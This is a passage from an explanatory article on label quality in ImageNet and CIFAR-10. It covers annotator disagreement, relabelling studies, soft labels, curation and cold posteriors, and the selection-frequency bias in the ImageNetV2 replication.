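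In the first task, called CONTAINS, annotators answered ImageNet's original question for each of these labels separately. An image's *selection frequency* for a class is the share of annotators who say the image contains that class. ImageNet's makers had in effect set a minimum selection frequency for the search word, but they never measured it for any other class.

In the second task, CLASSIFY, annotators saw the labels with high selection frequencies together, usually fewer than five per picture. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. Parts counted as separate objects, so a car and its wheel were two objects. If one person chose "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" and another chose "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", the researchers counted two objects and gave the dog whichever label more annotators had chosen.

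In the first task, annotators selected another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the pictures, and at least half as often for more than 70%. Pictures with several objects explain only part of this, because annotators often accepted as many as ten classes even when they saw a single object. They settled on far fewer when they had to choose between labels side by side, so much of the confusion came from how the question was asked.

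The second task showed that 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures contained objects from several classes. Models matched the official label on these pictures about ten percentage points less often than on the whole test set. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted the name of any object in the picture as correct, so the models had mostly named an object that was there.

### Helmets and uniforms

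In 650 of the 2,156 pictures, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the official label. Models still predicted the official label far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. The class "pickelhaube", a spiked German army helmet, is a typical case. Its pictures often show a soldier in full dress, and annotators considered the uniform the main object. Models predicted "pickelhaube", even though "military uniform" is also a class.

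Some invented numbers show why this lowers the loss. Suppose each class has 1,000 training pictures, 800 of the pickelhaube pictures also show a uniform, and 20 of the uniform pictures also show a pickelhaube. Of the 820 pictures with both, 800 are labelled "pickelhaube", so the loss on them is lowest when the classifier gives that label a probability of about 0.98. Searches for a pickelhaube nearly always return pictures that also show a uniform, but pickelhaubes seldom appear in searches for uniforms.

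A model that names the helmet has recognised an object in the picture. It passes over the object that most people consider the main one because of the search that found the picture. But Tsipras and colleagues did not test which features the models used, or ask people to guess the official label. If they had asked, someone who knew how ImageNet was made might also have answered "pickelhaube".

### Pairs that annotators could not separate

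For some pairs of classes, annotators accepted both labels for pictures of either class, but models still told some of these pairs apart well. Tsipras and colleagues think the search results for the two words overlapped so little that the labels stayed consistent without help from the annotators. On other pairs, even the best models were below 40% accuracy and did little better than chance at telling the two classes apart. The searches for these pairs had probably mixed up the pictures, and the annotators could not sort them out. Sometimes the task itself caused the confusion, as when the pages for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" gave annotators overlapping Wikipedia links.

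Success on the first kind of pair is consistent with both the conditional-probability reading and the object-recognition reading. If photographers and search engines correctly distinguish two breeds of terrier, a network can learn either a real difference that untrained annotators miss or a difference in where the pictures came from. Failures are easier to interpret because they occur where the words differ but the pictures apparently do not. Under either reading, a model can then only guess, because nothing in the pixels predicts the label.

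It is more telling when two classes show the same kind of object but their pictures still differ. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the class is full of sunglasses, just like the class "sunglasses". A model that tells the two classes apart must be using something other than the kind of object.

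Beyer and colleagues extended their desktop-computer comparison to 253 classes that people often cannot tell apart from other classes or that often appear together with them. They left out closely related animals. Across the range of classes, the best models of 2020 beat a random choice among the correct labels. On "cucumber", where a fifth of the pictures also have the label "zucchini", random choice would score 74.2%. VGG16, an older network, scored 70.5%, and one of the best models scored 93.2%. Some of this gain may come from a real ability to tell the two vegetables apart, since they look different.

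### Ferrets, tigers and canoes

Wild animals make up 27% of ImageNet's classes, and no wildlife expert helped build the dataset. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 specialists to check all 13,450 validation pictures in these 269 classes. The specialists judged 12.3% of the labels wrong, with error rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes, at least half of the labels were wrong.

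The worst class was "black-footed ferret", an endangered and mostly nocturnal American species. Only two of its 50 pictures showed one, and nearly all the others showed pet ferrets indoors. Sixty percent of the "centipede" pictures were wrong, and most of those showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. Herons and egrets made up 22% of the "crane" pictures, including a species of egret that has its own class. Luccioni and Rolnick blame the inexperience of both the photographers, whose descriptions the search engine relied on, and the annotators.

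Some classes were also poorly defined. The specialists found 11.5% of the classes unclear, such as one that combines "hognose snake" with "sand viper", a different species. Another 11.9% overlapped with other classes, despite the organisers' rule against this. For example, the classes include both "mongoose" and "meerkat", which is a kind of mongoose, and both "African elephant" and "tusker".

Errors like these do not average out when a network pools many similar pictures. Kisel and colleagues describe the class "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. It also contains small wild cats from South America, which have the same common name, and tigers. When the team classified the training pictures with an OpenCLIP model, using only the class names, it called 23.8% of the "tiger cat" pictures tigers. It also recognised 99.2% of the pictures in the "tiger" class. If these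 figures are right and the two classes are equally large, the share of tiger pictures labelled "tiger cat" is

0.238 / (0.238 + 0.992) = 0.19.

A network that minimises the loss should therefore give an ordinary picture of a tiger a probability of nearly one in five of being labelled "tiger cat". This is a correct estimate of the label, though it would be absurd as a claim about the animal. The estimate assumes that the tigers in the two classes look alike. If they differ, a network can use the difference to predict which label a picture has.

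The same procedure produced different mixtures of pictures in the training and validation sets. In the training set, the "canoe" class contains mostly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats. In the validation set it contains only kayaks, so a network that labels a kayak as a canoe is marked correct. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires.

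### Scores under better labels

When Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set, they kept the official label without review where all their models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, six models proposed labels. Five annotators saw up to eight of these labels at a time and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each. A statistical method then weighted the annotators by their estimated reliability. For animals, the official label counted as a sixth vote. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the team dropped the 3,163 pictures left with none. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of a picture's labels.

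The official labels score 90.02% by this measure, and Noisy Student (90.55%) and BiT-L (90.54%) scored slightly higher. BiT-L was one of the six models used to propose labels, but Noisy Student was not. As models improved, gains on the official labels also carried over less to the new ones. Among the weaker half of the models, an extra percentage point on the official labels corresponded to 0.86 of a point on the new ones, but among the stronger half it corresponded to only 0.51. Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the official labels and by 0.01 on the new ones. The strong models may have been approaching the limit of what the new labels can measure, but they had also learned to pick the official label from among several correct ones.

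In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked only for wrong labels. They used a ResNet-50's outputs to flag 5,440 suspicious ImageNet validation pictures and showed each to five people. For 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three people said the picture showed only what its official label named. When more careful reviewers checked a sample that included unflagged pictures, the estimated share with label problems rose to nearly 20%. More than half of the problems they found in the unflagged pictures were second objects, not false labels.

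Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 pictures where people agreed on a single label different from the official one, the ranking largely reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the official labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small one, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning systematic mistakes in the labels. Their method may exaggerate the reversal, though, because they used a ResNet-50 both to select the pictures and to generate the alternative labels, which gives similar networks an advantage. The ResNet-50 among the 34 models rose to second place.

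Relabelling also produces errors. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues compared earlier attempts and found that several teams had checked the same 57.2% of the validation pictures. Their labels matched for only 33% of the validation set, a little more than half of the pictures they had in common.

The most thorough relabelling so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, from August 2026. Seven trained annotators worked through the classes in related groups, revising the definitions as they went and seeing suggestions from models. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures contained several classes, and 3.8% contained no valid class. Earlier estimates of the share with several classes ranged from 11.0% to 21.6%. This share depends on how thoroughly annotators search. The seven annotators at first marked every object they could find, but later marked only those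 that stood out at first sight.

The table compares models trained on ImageNet's labels, models trained on captions, and multimodal language models, which are chatbots that also accept pictures. Every column of scores except the first uses the new labels, and the last two cover only pictures with exactly one new label.

| Model | Trained on | Official labels | New labels | Official label right | Official label wrong |
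|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP 2, large version | Captions | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | General data | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | General data | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |

EVA-02 still has the highest score, but its score barely rose when the labels accepted any visible object, while the language models gained five or six points. EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 16 points on pictures whose official label is right, but trails it by more than ten when the label is wrong. The mislabelled pictures are hard for every model, but difficulty alone would not reverse the order. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels seem to repeat its mistakes on pictures they have never seen, as the conditional-probability reading predicts. However, the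 annotators saw suggestions from an OpenCLIP model and later from multimodal language models, which may have biased their labels towards such models' answers.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. The team relabelled 625 classes and tested the encoder DINOv3 in two ways. One version compared each picture with the class names, while the other was a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the 11 most similar ImageNet training pictures and a larger encoder. The nearest-neighbour classifier scored higher where the official label was right (92.5% against 90.3%) but lower where it was wrong (27.1% against 36.0%). The larger encoder should have helped in both cases, so the training labels are the most likely cause of the drop.

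Better labels moved none of the 13 models in that study by more than two places in the overall ranking, but they cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. Part of that drop came from counting every answer as correct on the 4.3% of pictures with no valid class. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* leaves such pictures out and still finds large gains for language models.

Cleaner labels also help in training. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels disagreed with BiT-L's predictions. A ResNet-50 trained for 900 passes through the remaining pictures scored 77.4% on the official labels, up from 75.9%, and 83.3% on the new ones, up from 81.6%. *Re-labeling ImageNet* also reports gains from using a strong classifier to relabel the regions of all 1.28 million training pictures. In both cases, the new network's training depends partly on an older network's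 predictions.

### Do people agree with the models?

Progress on ImageNet still reflected real improvement as judged by people. Tsipras and colleagues also measured the selection frequency of the models' own predictions, and it rose with accuracy by more than the increase in matches with the official label could explain. When a more accurate model missed the official label, people were more likely to say that its answer was in the picture. For the best models of 2020, annotators accepted the predicted label almost as often as the official one, and were almost as likely to choose it as the main object.

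Beyer and colleagues found that the number of clear mistakes kept falling as models improved. In 2022, *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the mistakes that remained after the best models had passed 97% accuracy on a subset of pictures with several accepted labels. Nearly half of these supposed mistakes were acceptable answers, but about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

Human approval of a model's labels is a limited measure of progress. In the CLASSIFY task, annotators chose the official label for the main object in only about 80% of pictures, although it was on their short list. They also confused similar classes, such as dog breeds, more than the models did. When a model correctly names a breed that annotators don't know, their votes can't show whether it has learned about the dog or about patterns in the search results.

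## Annotator disagreement in CIFAR-10

ImageNet's annotators could accept a cluttered picture as long as it contained the object they were looking for. The students who labelled CIFAR-10, another standard collection from 2009, were told to reject any picture in which several objects were about equally prominent. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

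### Rules for rejecting pictures

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that groups at MIT and New York University built by searching the web for every non-abstract noun in WordNet. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each word and shrank them. The collection has since been withdrawn because web images may contain sensitive information, according to UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10*.

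In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) describes how each student labelled one class by going through the pictures found with its name or a narrower term, such as "ocean liner" for ships. As with ImageNet, people only decided which pictures to keep, but the test was stricter. They had to judge whether they would be "quite likely to say the category name" if asked for one basic category for the main object. A feather boa would fail this test for "quill", because another name comes to mind first.

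The students also rejected drawings and pictures with several equally prominent objects, even objects of the same class. They kept pictures with unusual viewpoints, cluttered backgrounds or partly hidden objects if it was still clear what the object was. When in doubt, they were to leave a picture out, since Krizhevsky thought it was worse to include a picture wrongly than to exclude one. They were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and the research team checked every label. To avoid further doubt, the class definitions excluded pickup trucks from both "automobile" and "truck".

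### Fifty answers per picture

A decade later, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured how much people still disagreed about the labels despite these rules. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to sort the 10,000 test pictures into the ten classes. Each person saw 200 pictures and clicked a label for each one, with the labels' positions changing from person to person. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials to check attention, and the team dropped 14 of the 2,571 participants for failing too many of these checks. The remaining 511,400 answers, about 51 per picture, make up the dataset CIFAR-10H.

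Most of the images were easy to label. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Aitchison reports that all annotators agreed on almost half of them, and that at most two dissented on more than three quarters. Peterson and colleagues found most of the uncertainty in about 30% of the images. Some of this uncertainty must come from the low resolution. Peterson and colleagues chose low-resolution images deliberately, because people seldom disagree about sharp photographs of distinct classes.

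A single label per picture hides this disagreement. In the earlier example of 100 identical pictures, annotators labelled 70 "mug" and 30 "cup", and the best output for "mug" was 0.7. If 50 people had labelled each picture and the dataset had kept only the most common answer, nearly all 100 would be labelled "mug" and the best output would be close to 1. More training data would not bring it back to 0.7, because the pipeline discarded the minority answers before training.

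Peterson and colleagues therefore trained networks on the full spread of people's answers for each picture, called a *soft label*. If q(y) is the share of people who chose class y and f(y) is the probability the network gives that class, the loss for a picture is −Σ q(y) log f(y), which is lowest when f equals q. With a *hard label*, q is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest.

They trained eight convolutional network designs from scratch with either hard or soft labels, using 9,000 of CIFAR-10's test pictures in each run. They then tested the networks on the 50,000 original training pictures and on other collections. The collection least like CIFAR-10 was ImageNet-Far, which they built from ImageNet classes less directly related to CIFAR-10's, such as ibexes and gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

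| Test pictures | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, hard labels | Loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels improved accuracy slightly for every network on every test set. They reduced the loss much more, largely because networks trained on them were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Soft labels didn't prevent many mistakes, and both networks still got about half of ImageNet-Far wrong.

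The same is true when pictures are altered to fool the networks. The researchers first trained networks on the usual 50,000 pictures, then trained them further on hard or soft labels. They then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. Compared with hard labels, soft labels roughly halved the loss after this attack. Accuracy improved for five of the eight designs, by as much as 12 percentage points (from 17% to 29%), but stayed the same for one and fell slightly for two. A stronger attack that repeats such changes many times reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft ones, so the networks were hardly robust in the usual sense of still classifying pictures correctly.

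### Could something cheaper than 50 annotators work?

Soft labels might help just because they discourage extreme outputs, regardless of how the annotators answered. Peterson and colleagues compared several alternatives, again starting from networks trained on the usual 50,000 pictures. One was *mixup*, which blends two pictures and mixes their labels in the same proportions. Another replaced each picture's answers with the average answers for its class, so every cat got the same soft label. The table gives the loss for one network, VGG, where lower is better. The last column uses CIFAR-10.1, a later test set of 2,000 other pictures from Tiny Images, with hard labels.

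| Further training | CIFAR-10H answers | CIFAR-10 labels | CIFAR-10.1 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Hard labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Hard labels with mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average answers for the class | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Answers for each picture | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| One answer drawn at random each time | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Annotators' answers about individual pictures clearly help predict how people will answer. On CIFAR-10.1, though, they reduced the loss by only 0.01 compared with class averages, and for another design, PyramidNet, class averages did slightly better. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10.1 seems to come from knowing that cats resemble dogs more than trucks, which takes far fewer annotations to learn. Hard labels were still slightly better than soft ones at predicting CIFAR-10's own labels, as expected under the conditional-probability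 reading. On CIFAR-10.1, soft labels gave a lower loss, even though the test labels are hard.

The method in the bottom row of the table uses a hard label, but draws a new one from the annotators' answers each time the picture comes up. Averaged over many draws, the loss is again −Σ q(y) log f(y), so the best output is the same as with soft labels, and the draws only add randomness to training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two methods by keeping the annotators' distribution fixed and varying only whether the network receives it as soft labels or as sampled hard ones.

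*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that studies of soft labels, including the one on CIFAR-10H, have not systematically tried *label smoothing* at different strengths. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the hard label and divides it equally among the classes, without extra annotation. Until the two are compared, the case for paying 50 people per picture is incomplete. The class averages above suggest that knowing which classes people confuse is useful, but they do not show how much of the gain smoothing alone would have achieved.

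There is also an argument for soft labels that does not depend on accuracy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) holds that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in perception, and that a classifier whose output is a distribution should train on one. The output then predicts how people will label an image. If 35 of 50 people call a blurred animal in CIFAR-10 a cat, an output of 0.7 correctly gives the chance that the next person will say "cat", but it need not be the probability that the animal is one.

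### What unanimous agreement does to a label

CIFAR-10H recovers disagreement about pictures that passed the students' rules, but not the pictures that failed them. Aitchison worked out what such curation does to the labels that remain, using a simple model. Suppose k annotators label a picture independently, each choosing class y with probability p_y, and the dataset keeps the picture only if they all agree. The chance that it survives with label y is p_y multiplied by itself k times, or p_y^k. Dividing by the chance that it survives with any label gives

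p(y | x, kept) = p_y^k / Σ p_y′^k.

This is the earlier selection formula, with s(x, y) equal to p_y^(k−1), the chance that the other annotators repeat the first one's answer.

Suppose three annotators choose between two classes, each with a 90% chance of choosing "cat" and a 10% chance of choosing "dog", and the dataset keeps only pictures on which all three agree. All three choose "cat" with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and "dog" with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The dataset therefore keeps 73% of such pictures and labels 0.729/0.730, or 99.9%, of them "cat". That share is smaller when the annotators are less sure.

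| Chance that one annotator says "cat" | Pictures kept | Kept pictures labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 75% | 44% | 96% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

Curation therefore removes most of the ambiguous pictures and makes the labels of those that remain look more certain than any annotator was. With ten annotators, the dataset would keep fewer than one in 100 of the pictures in the 60% row, and 98% of those kept would be labelled "cat".

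A network that minimises the loss on the kept pictures learns these sharper probabilities. Raising every probability to the power k is equivalent to multiplying every softmax score by k. Tripling the scores of 2, 1 and 0 for mug, cup and bowl changes their probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. The network's probabilities are correct for the curated dataset, including a test set curated in the same way, but overconfident for a new picture that one person will label. If that person would say "cat" 90% of the time, an output of 0.999 for "cat" has an expected loss of about 0.66 (using the unrounded value from the example), twice the 0.33 for an output of 0.9.

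Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. If the blurred animal is really a dog but 60% of people take it for a cat, the 77% of kept pictures labelled "cat" are all mislabelled, and the network learns to give "cat" a higher probability than the share of people who chose it.

### Cold posteriors

Aitchison developed this model to explain a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks. Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's adjustable numbers. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings, weighting each by how plausible it was before training (the *prior*) and how probable it makes the training labels (the *likelihood*). The resulting distribution over settings is the *posterior*. If the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, no other weighting should predict better on average.

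In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that networks often predicted better when the posterior was raised to the power 1/T, with the temperature T below one. Such a "cold" posterior puts more weight on the settings that already had the most. Suppose two settings are equally plausible beforehand, but one makes the training labels twice as probable. Bayes's rule gives that setting twice the weight of the other. At T = 1/3, it gets 2³, or eight, times the weight.

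Aitchison suggests that a factor of eight may be correct. If three people independently agreed on every label, each label represents three observations, and a parameter setting that makes one set of answers twice as probable makes all three sets eight times as probable. The usual likelihood counts only one set. A cold posterior with T of about 1/k, where k is the number of annotators, would make up for the uncounted labels. The match isn't exact, because the discarded pictures also hold information that the usual method ignores. In simulations with unanimous annotators, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/k.

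To test this on real pictures, Aitchison used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. The test compared 12,500 galaxies chosen at random with the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, keeping the mix of classes the same. Lowering the temperature changed the loss and the error rate by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones. This is the best evidence for the theory, but galaxies that people agree on are also easier to classify. A network that overestimates label noise would do badly on easy pictures however they were chosen.

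CIFAR-10H offered another test of the theory. Networks trained on one label per picture benefited greatly from a cold posterior, while networks trained on all of the roughly 50 labels benefited much less. But using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times as strong, which is much the same as lowering the temperature, as Aitchison acknowledges, so it would shrink the benefit of a cold posterior whether or not curation had caused it. Adding random errors to CIFAR-10's labels also made the benefit disappear and then reverse. This fits the theory, but it also fits any other explanation in which the original labels were less noisy than the model allowed for.

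### Altered pictures and poor priors

The main rival explanation is augmentation, the practice of altering the training pictures. When Izmailov and colleagues repeated Wenzel's CIFAR-10 experiment without augmentation in 2021, the cold posterior effect vanished. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. Although people had curated both datasets, the ordinary posterior did about as well as any colder one without augmentation, and the effect returned when augmentation was used.

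This is strong evidence against curation as the main cause on CIFAR-10. Aitchison had suspected from the high agreement in CIFAR-10H that the dataset's curation was equivalent to a large k, possibly above ten, which should have produced a strong effect. But people also agree when images are easy to label. One student labelled each image and the research team checked it, which is closer to two annotators than to ten, and the checkers could see the label, so their judgements were not independent. Noci and colleagues tried six temperatures between 0.001 and 1, so they could have missed the slight effect that such mild curation would produce.

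They also simulated strong curation. They trained a network on part of the data, used its output probabilities to draw several annotators' labels for each remaining picture, and kept only the pictures whose labels were unanimous. They found no cold posterior effect when they curated only the training set, but they did find one when they also curated the test set. This makes sense if the benefit of a cold posterior comes from matching the test set's sharper labels.

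Noci and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of SVHN, without augmentation, and found that the cold posterior effect appeared and grew stronger as the subsets shrank. A random subset is as curated as the full dataset, so Aitchison's theory predicts no change in the best temperature. A poor prior would explain the pattern, because the prior has more influence when there are fewer training images. They concluded that curation, augmentation and a poor prior can each cause the effect alone.

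In 2022, Kapoor and colleagues explained how augmentation does so. According to the summary in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), the usual method undercounts the data because it shows the network many altered versions of a picture but gives them too little total weight. This makes the likelihood too weak, so the network treats the labels as noisier than they are and fits them too loosely. A cold posterior strengthens the likelihood again. Aitchison's argument is similar, but it concerns uncounted annotators rather than uncounted versions of a picture.

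However, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that correcting the assumed label noise removes only part of the cold posterior effect, and in other work the effect persisted under a more principled treatment of augmentation. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold posterior helps only where the ordinary posterior underfits the training data, and that a wrong prior or likelihood can, but need not, cause this underfitting. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still lists several competing explanations, and adds that the effect may depend on how researchers approximate the posterior, which they cannot compute exactly for a large network.

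## Attempts to rebuild ImageNet

If classifiers' scores on ImageNet depend on how its images were collected and labelled, the same classifiers should score differently on a test set built another way. Some researchers have rebuilt ImageNet by repeating its original procedure. Others have kept its classes but chosen pictures by their captions, and others have changed the classes as well.

### Repeating the original procedure

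By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade choosing models by their scores on the same ImageNet validation pictures, which might have inflated those scores. Yadav and Bottou checked for a similar problem in MNIST using digits that its makers had set aside. ImageNet had no such set, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures by following the original steps in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*.

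The team searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's, because things such as cars and mobile phones had changed since. Workers on Mechanical Turk then repeated the original labelling task on grids of 48 candidates, and at least ten people judged each picture. Every grid also contained some ImageNet validation pictures, so the team could measure selection frequencies for old and new pictures under the same conditions.

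The new test set, ImageNetV2, has three versions, each with ten pictures per class drawn from the same pool of candidates. The "matched" version copies the spread of selection frequencies in each ImageNet class. For example, if 40% of the goldfish pictures in the validation set had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. The second version is a random sample of pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the third contains the ten pictures with the highest selection frequencies in each class. The researchers also removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

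| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original validation pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. Accuracy varies by 14 points between the three versions, even though they share a source, a search procedure and a labelling task. Accuracy varied by about as much among nearly all the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

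The matched version should have been the most like ImageNet, and "ImageNetV2" usually refers to this version. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. The best model's *top-5 accuracy*, the share of images whose label is among the model's five most likely classes, fell from 96% to 90%. The 2013 competition winner had reached 89% on the original task, so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

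Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, because with 10,000 pictures a score is uncertain by at most about one point. Overuse of the old test set is also an unlikely explanation. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the same pictures, so they should have lost more than earlier ones. Instead they lost slightly less, and the scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

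Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern with their new test set for CIFAR-10, where accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points and the slope was 1.69. They point out that overuse of the old test set could still have raised every model's old score by the same amount, which would not change the slope.

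They also offer a simple model of how such a regular pattern could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier's accuracy α satisfies

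Φ⁻¹(α) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

If a new test set is harder on average but has the same spread of difficulty, Φ⁻¹(α) falls by the same amount for every classifier. Lowering it by 0.33 gives scores close to the actual ones, even for Fisher vectors, a method from before deep networks.

| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Accuracy predicted by a shift of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
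| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.4% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.8% |

Classifiers thus perform as if the new pictures were all somewhat harder, but the model doesn't explain why. Recht and colleagues suspected that the cause was small differences in how people had annotated the pictures.

### Why matching picked harder pictures

A selection frequency based on ten people's votes is only an estimate of the share of all annotators who would accept a picture. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that matching pictures on these estimates makes the new set harder than the old one, even if the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low.

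Suppose every picture is either clear, meaning 90% of annotators would accept it, or unclear, meaning 60% would. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 ImageNet pictures are clear, because annotators have already filtered them, but only 200 of 1,000 new candidates from Flickr are. If ten people vote on each picture, the chance of getting exactly nine votes is 39% for a clear picture and 4% for an unclear one.

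| Source | Clear pictures with nine votes | Unclear pictures with nine votes | True selection frequency of these pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 310 | 8 | 89% |
| Flickr | 77 | 32 | 81% |

When ImageNet pictures that got nine votes are matched with Flickr pictures that got nine votes, 29% of the Flickr pictures will be unclear, compared with 3% in ImageNet. Unclear pictures are so common among the Flickr candidates that many reach nine votes by luck.

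Using more annotators reduces the bias but does not remove it. In an illustrative model by Engstrom and colleagues, true selection frequencies average 50% on Flickr and 60% in ImageNet. With n annotators, a share n/(n + 4) of the matched set has the same distribution of true selection frequencies as ImageNet, and the rest has that of unfiltered Flickr pictures. That share is 71% with ten annotators and 91% with 40.

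The votes used for matching can't be used to detect the problem, because those votes are why the lucky pictures were included. So the team had 40 new annotators judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for the matched version of ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 had been two points ahead in the earlier experiment. Both averages were higher this time, probably because the team accepted only workers with good records and paid them more.

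To check that these changes hadn't caused the reversal, the team also reanalysed the original votes. They matched pictures using five votes each and kept the rest for checking. The five votes overstated the chosen pictures' average selection frequency by two to three points. Matching with five votes per picture instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

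The team then estimated how accurate models would be if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet. Weighting each picture according to its 40 new votes reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. This correction is too small because 40 votes are still a noisy measure. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one annotator at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. On that estimate, the bias explains about 8 of the 11.7 points.

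The slope of the line relating old and new scores also fell, to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that better models' scores drop less on the new pictures. There is also no sign that they drop more, as would be expected if the old pictures had been overused.

The 3.6-point figure depends on the shape the team assumed for the distribution of true frequencies, although changing the number of free parameters made little difference. Some of the remaining gap may also be bias, because the correction ignores differences in how strict annotators are. The ImageNet pictures had also satisfied two groups of annotators, years apart and perhaps with different standards, whereas the new ones had satisfied only one.

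The correction explains why the scores fell, but the three versions of ImageNetV2 show that the models are still sensitive to how clear a picture is. Both the object-recognition reading and the conditional-probability reading predict this sensitivity. ImageNetV2 is also a poor test of whether networks have learned the quirks of ImageNet's labels, because it repeats the procedure that produced them. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports that structural problems carry over to ImageNetV2 at a similar rate. A network that names the spiked helmet and ignores the uniform would probably do well on both test sets.

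### Choosing pictures by caption

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) kept ImageNet's classes but used no annotators. They took pictures from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures from web pages and their accompanying text. A picture qualified for a class if its text contained one of the class's WordNet names and was close in meaning to the class's name and definition, as measured by comparing embeddings from CLIP's text encoder.

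About 21 million pictures met the first condition. The second condition is needed because a word can have several meanings. "Puma", for example, is one of WordNet's names for the cougar, but on the web it usually means a brand. The researchers set the threshold as high as they could without losing many classes. They also dropped pictures that fitted more than one class, those marked as unsafe, and the 1.1% in which the class name was written in the picture.

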